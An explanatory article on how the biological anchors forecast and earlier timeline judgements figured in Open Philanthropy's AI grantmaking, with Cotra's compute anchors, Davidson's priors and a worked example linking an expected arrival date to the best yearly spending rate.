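# How the Biological Anchors Report Figured in Open Philanthropy's AI Grantmaking and Pace of Spending

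## Open Philanthropy and its first judgement on AI, 2015–2019

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. It also funds global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and pandemic preparedness. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on its staff, drafted a long forecast of when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The draft is usually called the biological anchors report because it compares the computation needed to train such an AI with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. People disagree about how much the forecast affected the foundation's spending. AI had already been a priority at Open Philanthropy for four years when Cotra wrote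 it, based on a far rougher estimate of when such AI would arrive.

### The money and the decisions

Open Philanthropy's staff profile *Dustin Moskovitz* lists Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna as its main funders. The two signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, when Tuna was 25, and she founded their foundation, Good Ventures, the next year, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). The pledge commits signatories to giving away at least half of their wealth, during their lifetimes or in their wills, but Karnofsky (2012) reported in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that Moskovitz and Tuna aimed to give away the majority of their net worth within their lifetimes.

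Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and later ran Open Philanthropy. In a conversation with Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, Tuna recalled that most people had told the couple to follow their passions, advice that had not helped them much. They worked with GiveWell to set up a separate research and grantmaking project instead of hiring staff at Good Ventures. That project became Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants to the couple, who make the final decision.

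Beliefs about when AI will transform the world can affect three decisions by a funder like Open Philanthropy. The first is the pace of spending, the share of its available money that it gives away each year, because money held back for the 2050s cannot reduce a danger that arrives in the 2030s. The second is which AI work to fund, since a distant date leaves decades to build up academic fields, while a close one favours research on systems like those that already exist. The third is how to divide money between AI and other causes, such as malaria or the treatment of chickens. A funder can rank AI above its other causes and still give it little money that year, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016.

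### How AI came onto the list

Karnofsky had started as a sceptic. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that had argued for years that a powerful AI might pursue goals at odds with human values. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, and he took this as a sign that the experts had good answers to them. Open Philanthropy's 2016 document *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how he gave up that inference. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning and came to suspect that their colleagues had not engaged with the question. Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book whose message seemed to Karnofsky much like MIRI's. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but at least one mainstream researcher,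 Stuart Russell, agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms he read unpersuasive.

By early 2015 Karnofsky thought the risk was real. That year the foundation helped fund a round of research grants run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, and engaged Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the institute, to survey the field. Karnofsky wrote that during the same year he also changed his mind considerably about how soon transformative AI might come. So his concern about the danger came first, and the nearer date made a cause he was already investigating more appealing.

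### The judgement of May 2016

The foundation announced in 2016 that it would make AI risk a major priority, and explained itself in a series of posts. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition which a system could meet in any of these ways:

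- It could do, without human help, all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

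The term "transformative AI" is deliberately wider than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. An AI that transformed biology and could do little else would count, and it would not need to be conscious. The wide definition makes an early date more likely because AI could meet it in many ways, and Karnofsky wrote that this mattered to his forecast.

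He put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also arrive at 10 percent or more. He was highly confident that it would arrive at no less than 1 percent. In a later post, Open Philanthropy restated the claim as a chance of at least 10 percent by 2036. It added that by then developments in AI might have more or less settled what the effects would be, even if those effects had not yet happened, much as the industrial revolution may by 1810 have already been bound to transform the world, although most of its effects came later.

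Karnofsky relied for published evidence on a study of timelines by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who had followed the small field of AI forecasting since 2011. Muehlhauser thought only one survey of experts was worth much. In it, Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited living AI scientists when they would see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", a system able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070, the means were 2034, 2072 and 2168, and individual answers varied enormously. Both the median and the mean put the 10 percent mark within Karnofsky's 20 years, even though the survey's milestone was stricter than his. But Karnofsky distrusted this survey, as he did all the others, because he believed the respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the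 question into parts.

Muehlhauser also looked at extrapolations of trends in computing. Forecasters had estimated how much computation the human brain does, then asked when a computer of that power would be affordable. By one method, it already was, at about $3 an hour. By another, from the research group AI Impacts, machines would compete with a person paid $100 an hour sometime between 2027 and 2055. Muehlhauser gave these exercises very little weight because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Cotra would later use the same uncertain quantity as one of the starting points for a much more elaborate argument in her report.

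Asked what anyone knew about the date, he answered "Very little", and gave a 70 percent interval of 10 to 120 years, which he described as unstable. He had also noticed that he could sometimes change another forecaster's mind about one piece of their reasoning, such as the lesson of past failed predictions, and their overall date would hardly move. He suspected that their estimates had never depended on those pieces of reasoning, and that the same might be true of his own.

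Karnofsky gave most weight to a set of private discussions. His main technical advisers were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all friends and early in their research careers. Over several months they listed "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines, and the foundation brought in three more young researchers to help refine the list. The argument was roughly that progress would be slow if intelligence needs a different algorithm for each of hundreds of abilities. But if a few general methods cover most of them, as deep learning's recent successes in vision, speech and Go suggested they might, solving a handful of problems could be enough. The list did not look especially long, several items might share a solution, and none clearly called for decades of trial and error. Taken together, the participants' own estimates implied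 a chance of 10 percent or more within 20 years.

Karnofsky arrived at the figure by weighing the surveys, the trends and the conversations, without a quantitative model. He said he would have chosen a lower one if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, if the advisers had given lower odds, if surveys had put the 10 percent point much further off, or if computing trends had left brain-scale machines several decades away. To show that 10 percent was more than an expression of ignorance, he compared it with the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, which he put at 5 percent or less.

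An outsider could check little of this, as Karnofsky conceded, and he did not expect to convince readers who lacked his relationship with the advisers. Three friends are a small and unrepresentative sample, and people who work on a technology may well be too hopeful about it. Still, he needed to show only that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was not negligible, and the evidence seems adequate for that. A 10 percent chance by 2036 is as consistent with even odds by 2045 as with even odds by 2120, and Karnofsky himself thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away. A funder can decide to enter a field on such a figure, but would need year-by-year probabilities to work out how fast to spend.

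### What the date was needed for

Open Philanthropy judged every cause by its importance (how many people a problem affects and how deeply), its neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and its tractability (whether more money or effort would help). Karnofsky considered each of these in turn in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 post that made the case for working on AI risk.

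He judged importance by expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. He thought the stakes of transformative AI were so far above those of anything in the foundation's work on American policy that they more than made up for a 10 percent chance of mattering within 20 years. It was fairly easy to show that the risks were neglected. Only a few small organisations worked on them, with little connection to mainstream machine learning, and the only comparably large private funder the foundation knew of, Elon Musk, was by then concentrating on OpenAI, which was a nonprofit research company at the time.

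Tractability had long been his main reservation. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical work done today would be irrelevant. He now gave this objection less weight, partly because it is weaker if transformative AI is less than 20 years away. He had also come across technical problems that seemed worth solving whenever it arrived. The forecast therefore made both the stakes more pressing and present work more likely to be useful.

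Karnofsky said that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have considered AI important enough to be one of the foundation's focus areas, but the foundation would not have ranked it as highly as it planned to that year. People are not always good judges of what they would have done with different beliefs, so this statement calls for a little caution. It does fit the order of events in 2015, when the investigation of AI risk was already under way before he changed his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive.

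AI's high priority did not bring it much money at first. Karnofsky called AI a larger "bet" than any other focus area that year, but explained that he meant senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Few grants were ready to make. He warned that it could be a long time before the foundation was recommending large sums, and the plans he listed were mostly to talk to researchers, look for technical problems worth funding and train people. He preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios to work that relied on a precise prediction. That preference limits how much any forecast date could have influenced the early grants, since a fellowship for doctoral students is reasonable to fund whether transformative AI is 15 years away or 50.

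### Saving, and the division among worldviews

The foundation also had to decide how fast to spend. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, described a yearly budget of 5 percent of the available capital, which actual grants did not reach. He compared each possible grant with the "last dollar", the money the foundation would grant as it exhausted its capital. If a dollar saved will eventually do more good than a dollar granted now, it is better to wait.

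His guess about that last dollar depended partly on AI. He wrote that in several years transformative AI might look more clearly imminent, and that there might then be billions of dollars' worth of good opportunities to reduce its risks. This was one of several ways the foundation might find much better uses for its money than GiveWell's top charities, and he offered a deliberately crude calculation. He assumed four such possibilities, one of them being that an outstanding cause like AI or biosecurity would turn out to have room for billions of dollars. He gave each an independent 10 percent chance of making the last dollar do five times as much good as a gift to those charities today. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Even if the saved money did no good otherwise, its expected value would be 0.34 × 5, or about 1.7 times that of giving to the top charities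 now.

In this calculation, the prospect of transformative AI was a reason to save, because in 2016 the foundation could see few good AI grants, expected better ones to appear, and wanted to have money for them when they did. Karnofsky called the conclusion a very tentative guess, and other considerations weighed against it, including a wish to avoid raising and cutting budgets each time he changed his mind.

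By January 2018 Open Philanthropy had given up looking for one standard by which to compare all its grants. It explained in an update on its priorities that some comparisons depend on questions that evidence may never settle, such as how much a chicken's suffering matters relative to a person's, or how much weight to give people not yet born. A funder that assigns probabilities to the answers and maximises expected good will tend to put nearly all its money into one kind of giving. To avoid this, the foundation proposed dividing its capital among "worldviews", broad sets of debatable beliefs that each favour a certain kind of giving. The longtermist worldview judges grants by their effect on the long-run future of civilisation, while near-termist worldviews judge them by their effect on people, or people and animals, alive now or in the near future.

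The shares it stated were rough and provisional:

| Purpose | Likely allocation |
|---|---|
| Longtermist giving, including AI and biosecurity | At least 50% of all available capital |
| "Straightforward charity", in practice GiveWell's recommendations | About 10% of available capital |
| Policy work | At least $50 million a year for about five years |
| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year for about five years |
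| Farm animal welfare | Substantial, amount undecided |

The categories overlap. For example, research on pandemics can serve both science and the long-run future. AI had no separate figure, and the funders of Good Ventures had the final say on the division.

The argument for giving longtermism the largest share rested partly on beliefs about AI. The foundation imagined the worldviews as people who could strike bargains before knowing the facts, for example that the longtermist would receive extra money if the risk of civilisation's collapse proved high. If the foundation's views on transformative AI were right, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-run future, and the longtermist would now receive more money under such a bargain. The update also based its argument on the enormous number of people who might live in the future and on how little other philanthropists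 were doing. Longtermist giving therefore had a provisional claim to half or more of the capital two years before the biological anchors report existed.

### The pace before the report

Actual spending rose quickly and then levelled off. Karnofsky reported that the grants the foundation finished investigating in 2015 came to under $20 million, and he expected more than $100 million for 2016. *Facebook Fortune*, a press profile of Tuna and Moskovitz, cites a Forbes estimate that the couple had more than $9 billion at about that time, so $100 million was a little over 1 percent of their fortune. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* reports well over $100 million across six main programmes, including AI, and about $70 million more to charities through GiveWell. The total for 2019 was over $200 million.

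The AI grants within these sums went mainly to institutions and people. The largest AI recommendation of 2018 was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In 2019 the foundation renewed its support for two nonprofits, Ought and MIRI (which it had funded since 2016), and took on a second class of AI Fellows.

The foundation chose to spend slowly. In 2018 it considered whether to expand its near-termist budgets or hold the money for later longtermist work, which had fewer grants ready to make. It decided to err on the side of holding the money until it was more confident in its priorities, and expected that several more years could pass before it substantially increased its giving. It had few settled views at that point, so it set up a research team to develop them.

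### One question for the research team

The foundation had checked its assumptions before. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* records that in 2017 David Roodman examined the effects of imprisonment for the criminal justice programme, and Cotra wrote a report on whether hens are better off in cage-free systems. The foundation's new "worldview investigations" were to do the same for the debatable beliefs that determined which causes it chose. The only example in its plan for 2019 was Karnofsky's belief that there was a nontrivial likelihood of transformative AI by 2036. The researchers were to set out the arguments for and against in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them. The foundation said it would count it as a major benefit if either it or its critics changed their minds.

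Nick Beckstead led the work at first, and it proved harder than expected. No question fell within a single academic field, so an analyst had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in any. The team began with various questions about AI risk but, as it revised its estimates of how long each would take, narrowed its work to whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky reported that the team had three fairly late-stage drafts on different aspects of that question and one new hire, Tom Davidson.

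He also wrote about what the answers were for. The foundation needed to divide capital between longtermist and near-termist giving, choose among longtermist causes and choose among near-termist ones. He called the worldview investigations crucial to the first two choices and less so to the third, which he left to a separate team under Alexander Berger.

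## The 2020 report and the probabilities the leadership drew from it

Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to help answer the research team's question about the next couple of decades. In it, she traced the project to discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the foundation's technical advisers, but said the conclusions were her own. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. In September, Cotra posted the report on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, with a spreadsheet and code that let readers enter their own numbers. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* puts the report's length at more than 200 pages, including appendices.

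The report is about the cost of training AI models. Engineers train a model by having it attempt a task a huge number of times and adjusting it slightly after each attempt. Every attempt uses computation, which costs money. Karnofsky explained in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that the report estimates what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to pay for it.

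### Six estimates of the computation required

Cotra first asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She measured this in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. Nobody knew the answer, so she made six estimates, each based on a different biological quantity, or "anchor".

Three of the anchors start from the size of the brain. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed a transformative model would need ten times that, in case engineers design less efficiently than evolution. At the proportions usual in existing neural networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training cost then follows from a formula:

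training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

- F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", roughly the work a person gets through in one second.
- H is the horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds the model must work before anyone can tell whether it did well.
- KP^α is the number of attempts the model needs, where P is its number of parameters and K and α come from experience with existing models. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many attempts.

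The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning a new profession might work for months before its trainers could judge the result. It would also need an enormous number of such attempts. Cotra thought any value from one second to several years was plausible, so she divided the range into short, medium and long horizons with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. Each step up multiplies the horizon by about a thousand and the computation needed for training by slightly more.

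Cotra had arguments for both long and short horizons. Evolution selected people for abilities that pay off over years, such as learning a skill quickly, and training might have to select for them too. On the other hand, trainers can have a model imitate experts, reward steps that look sensible to a human judge, or break a long piece of reasoning into short ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota used a horizon of about two minutes and had beaten strong players, although Cotra said a game lasts about twenty minutes.

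Cotra spent less time on the other three anchors. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds (32 years) a person takes to reach full productivity, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. She raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. OpenAI, for example, had trained its language model GPT-3 on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.

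The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. Its rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes, which is much easier than searching among all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon do the same. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, so if the anchor were right, it should cost only about $2 million to train a mouse-sized model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does, and nobody had built one.

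For the evolution anchor, she estimated all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode worm doing 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying these numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
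| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is ten times higher than the calculation above implies because of a correction that Cotra applied to every anchor. She reasoned that if a small amount of computation were enough, some company would already have made a fortune from it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP, which cost around $1 million. She gave amounts below that almost no probability and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, and had little effect on the others.

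The weights are judgements, and Cotra expected other people's to differ. She treated the long-horizon anchor as the naive default and thought there was an 80 percent chance that this much computation or less would be enough. She could see how someone might put that chance at a third, but not much lower. She was more confident about the evolution anchor, giving a 90 percent chance that matching all the computation in the history of animal life would be enough. She argued that programs like AlphaStar already did impressive things with less computation than she estimated evolution used in a second.

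### From a requirement to a date

The table describes 2020. To project the requirement and the available computation for later years, the model uses three trends: better algorithms reduce the requirement, better chips make computation cheaper, and the most that anyone will pay for one training run rises. For each year, the model calculates how much computation the largest budget can buy and how much of the probability in the requirement distribution lies below that amount. This share is roughly the probability that transformative AI has arrived by that year.

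The year 2050 shows how this works with the model's default settings:

1. In 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The price halves every two and a half years, so after ten halvings a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰.
2. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. That sum doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the output of the largest economy. If that economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3 percent a year, spending reaches the limit in the early 2040s and is about $500 billion in 2050.
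3. Multiplying the two gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP, the most that anyone could buy for a single run in 2050.
4. The requirement halves every two years from 2025, which divides it by about 5,800. The medium-horizon anchor falls from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The medium-horizon requirement and the three cheaper ones are therefore comfortably affordable in 2050, but the long-horizon requirement is still about 80 times too expensive. The weights of the four affordable anchors add up to 65 percent. This sum is cruder than the real calculation because each anchor is a wide distribution, so part of the medium-horizon distribution is still unaffordable in 2050 and part of the long-horizon one is affordable.

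The model can also limit the total improvement in algorithms. If they can reduce the requirement only a hundredfold, the medium-horizon anchor stays at 3 × 10³² FLOP, slightly more than the available compute, and the combined weight of the anchors within reach drops to 35 percent. The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, and its requirement is close to the available compute around 2050, which helps explain why the forecast reaches even odds at about that time.

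The same arithmetic for 2036 gives a budget of about $45 billion, enough for a training run of 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. By then the short-horizon requirement has fallen to about 2 × 10²⁹, just within that limit, while the genome anchor, the next lowest, still requires more than a hundred times as much compute as the budget can buy. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 therefore depends mostly on the short-horizon anchor and slightly on the lifetime anchor. If the budget covers about half of the short-horizon anchor's distribution and nearly all of the lifetime anchor's, the probability is around 15 percent.

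Karnofsky summarised the report as giving transformative AI a chance of more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100. The evolution anchor alone, which he considered very conservative, gave about 50 percent by 2100. People usually quoted Cotra's median as 2050, including when Cotra answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2021. A difference of a few years matters little in a forecast whose estimates of the training computation required span more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

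### How much weight the forecast could bear

Cotra called the report a work in progress, warned that she might edit it substantially, and asked readers not to share its graphs on Facebook or Twitter. Her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), added that the report might well contain errors and that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". In a reading list published in 2024, Open Philanthropy stated that it has no institutional view on AI, since its staff often disagree.

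According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra also said that she spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement and relatively little on chip prices, algorithms and spending. Those three inputs affect the date as much as the requirement does. With the other inputs at their default settings, if training budgets stopped growing at $1 billion, that budget would buy only about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2050, too little to meet the medium-horizon anchor.

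Some of the biology is weakly supported as well. Cotra's allowances for how far human designs fall short of evolved ones relied partly on Christiano's brief comparison of technologies with their natural counterparts. He found that machines tend to be roughly ten to a thousand times worse in energy use and a thousand to a hundred thousand times worse in manufacturing cost. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a 2025 discussion of the foundation's record, one participant defended the report as better than any other method of forecasting AI, but called the support for this step "very small and fragile". *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mainly criticizes the report's ecumenical approach, which averages over six incompatible theories. Such an average can look like a considered forecast even if none of the six is close to the truth.

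Karnofsky considered why the forecast might be too early or too late. It could be too early because it assumes that transformative AI will probably follow once someone can pay for the computation. Researchers might not find a way to give a model millions of attempts at something like scientific research, or trial and error might never produce human reasoning at any scale. Karnofsky would not bet on the last possibility. He thought critics had a poor record of predicting what AI systems would fail to do, and a missing breakthrough would make the forecast too early only if researchers could not achieve the breakthrough within decades.

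The estimate could also be too late. Researchers might find a much more efficient way to train models, or AI that was not yet transformative might earn enough money, and speed up research enough, to bring transformative AI sooner. Some of the report's technical reviewers thought Cotra had put too much weight on long horizons. Guille Costa, an intern at the foundation, compared the most impressive things honeybees do with what AI systems could do, and estimated that the AI systems used about a thousand times less computation, which was a little evidence for an earlier date. Karnofsky noted that bees do a wider range of things than the programs Costa compared them with, so the true gap may be smaller.

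Karnofsky was more convinced by the arguments that the forecast was too late, and events have since supported that view. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credited the report with foreseeing the AI boom but no longer considered a date in the 2050s plausible. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her median to an earlier date.

### The reports by Carlsmith and Davidson

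Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computation from a report that her colleague Joseph Carlsmith published in 2020. Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how powerful a computer would have to be to match the brain. One starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which passes a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, for a total of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Reproducing each signal might take anything from one FLOP to many. Carlsmith's range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and a $10,000 graphics chip could already do 10¹⁴.

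Muehlhauser had dismissed this quantity in 2016 because estimates of it varied so much. Carlsmith's range still spans a factor of 10,000, but a tenfold error about the brain moves the date in Cotra's forecast by less than a decade. She estimates that making the AI model ten times larger raises the training cost about a hundredfold. With the default settings, falling prices and better algorithms together offset that increase in about seven years, or in about five while budgets are also growing.

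The AI scientists Muehlhauser spoke to had objected that software, not hardware, would hold progress back. Carlsmith replied to this objection in *New report on how much computational power it takes*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy to introduce his report. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so an estimate of the computation needed for training already covers some of the difficulty of the software. Training a model the size of a brain also takes far more computation than running one, which explains why cheap brain-scale computers had not led to human-level AI.

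Tom Davidson took almost the opposite approach in his 2021 report on "semi-informative priors", which ignores how AI works and how close artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, who heard each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036, a date he chose partly so readers could compare his answer with Karnofsky's from 2016.

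In the simplest version each year is one trial. Suppose that in 1956 the chance of success in the first year was p, and that n years of failure have followed. The probability of success within the next m years is then

m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, sets p at one half and gives 16/81, or about 20 percent. But that p implies even odds of AGI arriving in the field's first year. Davidson looked at how often other ambitious technologies had succeeded and preferred a p of about 1/300, which gives 16/379, or about 4 percent.

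Because effort in AI has grown quickly, measuring trials by researchers' work or by computation, instead of by years, raises the estimate to about 8 or 15 percent, respectively. Davidson combined these versions, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. His central estimate for 2100 was 20 percent.

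These answers are lower than Cotra's, partly because AGI is a harder target than transformative AI. They also leave out evidence that the field was getting close, such as the recent successes of deep learning. They still give some support to the 2016 judgement, because even without that evidence the method put the chance of AGI by 2036 at nearly one in ten. Davidson's answer was not completely independent of Cotra's, though, because the version based on computation used her forecasts of prices and spending.

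### Karnofsky's figures in 2021

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used the reports in *Most Important Century* (2021), a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in human history. He published the series on his blog, Cold Takes, which he wrote outside his work at Open Philanthropy. In it he described what he called PASTA, AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. He put the chance of PASTA being developed at 10 percent or more by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

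| Forecast | What it is about | By 2036 | Even odds | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cotra, 2020, as Karnofsky summarised it | Transformative AI | More than 10% | About 2055 | About 80% |
| Davidson, 2021 | AGI | 8% | After 2100 | 20% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | PASTA | At least 10% | About 2060 | About two in three |

His figures follow Cotra's but are slightly more cautious. In his summary of her report, he wrote that he suspected it erred on the late side but preferred to be conservative with a claim this large. He also checked his view against a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In *Are we trending toward transformative AI?*, he wrote that the survey's conclusions were broadly in line with his, but that there were signs the respondents had not thought very hard about the questions.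 In 2016 he had made much the same complaint about surveys.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, an answer to a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, he called Cotra's method "the biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines, meaning evidence he could examine for himself rather than the opinions of people he trusted. In 2016 he had relied mainly on trust. He summarized how he used the report in the title of another essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The report persuaded him that during this century people will probably be able to afford even some of the most extreme amounts of computation that transformative AI might need. He was much less confident about any particular year, and said he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method.

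### What the report added to the 2016 judgement

For the probability by 2036, the evidence supports the reading that the report only recorded and strengthened what Open Philanthropy's leaders already believed. In 2021, Karnofsky still put that probability at 10 percent or more, although only 15 of the original 20 years remained. With a constant yearly chance, 10 percent over 20 years becomes about 7.6 percent over 15, so repeating the figure implied a yearly chance about a third higher. But both figures were lower limits, and a change that small could be rounding.

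The agreement between the two judgements is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Amodei contributed to both and they could share his mistakes. Cotra offered a calculation that sceptics could, and did, criticise in detail.

Little in the foundation's plans suggests that the report led to an immediate change of course. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* lists Cotra's draft with Carlsmith's and Davidson's reports as completed research on the team's question. The foundation had recommended over $200 million of grants in both 2019 and 2020, and expected to do so again in 2021. It wanted to know how quickly to increase its giving, but the model it had built to answer that covered only near-termist causes. The researchers' next task on AI was to work out what risks transformative AI might pose and what those risks meant for the foundation's priorities.

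For the years after 2036, the report added to what Karnofsky already believed. In 2016 he had given no date for even odds and thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away. By 2021 he thought it more likely than not by 2060. The two views are compatible, since a one in three chance of no transformative AI by 2100 is still substantial. But a date for even odds gives some guide to how fast to spend, which the minimum probability he stated in 2016 did not.

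Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher whose own median was about 2032, suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum that moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 might change few people's decisions about what to work on. Cotra replied that it would affect Open Philanthropy's prioritisation, and that the foundation was trying to do projects that could convince it of much shorter timelines than hers. By then she was working on how much the "last long-termist dollar" could reduce the risk of catastrophe.

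## How an expected arrival date changes the best pace of spending

A foundation that wants to make transformative AI safer can grant money now or invest it and grant it later. Investing earns a return, and in a few years the foundation may know more about which work helps and have more people to fund. But transformative AI may arrive before the money is spent. By then its developers will have made it safe or failed to, so the money may no longer help. The sooner the foundation expects transformative AI to arrive, the more it risks by waiting.

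In 2016, Karnofsky argued for saving because better AI grants would appear later. A nearer arrival date for AI weakens that argument but doesn't refute it. If grants will be much better in ten years, it makes sense to wait for them when AI is probably 30 years away, but not when it is probably six.

### A worked example

A short calculation gives an idea of how much the date can matter. It is an illustration and not Open Philanthropy's own model. It makes three assumptions:

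- Returns to each year's spending are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the year's budget adds the same amount of good. Going from $100 million to $200 million helps as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.
- Transformative AI has the same chance, h, of arriving in any year.
- Money left over when it arrives is worthless.

Suppose the funder has W dollars and gives away the same share, s, every year, so it spends sW this year. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount the funder is already spending, so an extra dollar this year is worth 1/(sW).

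If the funder invests that dollar at a return of r, it has 1 + r dollars to add to next year's grants. By then the whole fund will be W(1 − s)(1 + r), and the funder will be spending the share s of it, so each extra dollar will be worth 1/[sW(1 − s)(1 + r)]. There is also only a 1 − h chance that AI has not arrived in the meantime. Multiplying these together gives the expected value of saving the dollar:

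(1 − h) × (1 + r) / [sW(1 − s)(1 + r)] = (1 − h) / [sW(1 − s)]

At the best pace, the funder cannot gain by moving a dollar from one year to the next, so a dollar must be worth the same either way:

1/(sW) = (1 − h) / [sW(1 − s)]

This simplifies to s = h. The best share to spend each year equals the chance that AI arrives in a year.

With logarithmic returns to spending, the investment return doesn't affect how fast to spend, because two effects cancel exactly. A higher investment return means a saved dollar buys more, but it also makes the funder richer next year, when an extra dollar does less good.

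A median date gives the value of h. If the median is M years away, there is an even chance that AI has not arrived after M years, so (1 − h)^M = 1/2, and h = 1 − 2^(−1/M).

| Year of the decision | Median date | Years away | Best share to spend per year | Grants from a $10 billion fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | 30 | 2.3% | $230 million |
| 2022 | 2040 | 18 | 3.8% | $380 million |
| 2025 | 2031 | 6 | 10.9% | $1.09 billion |

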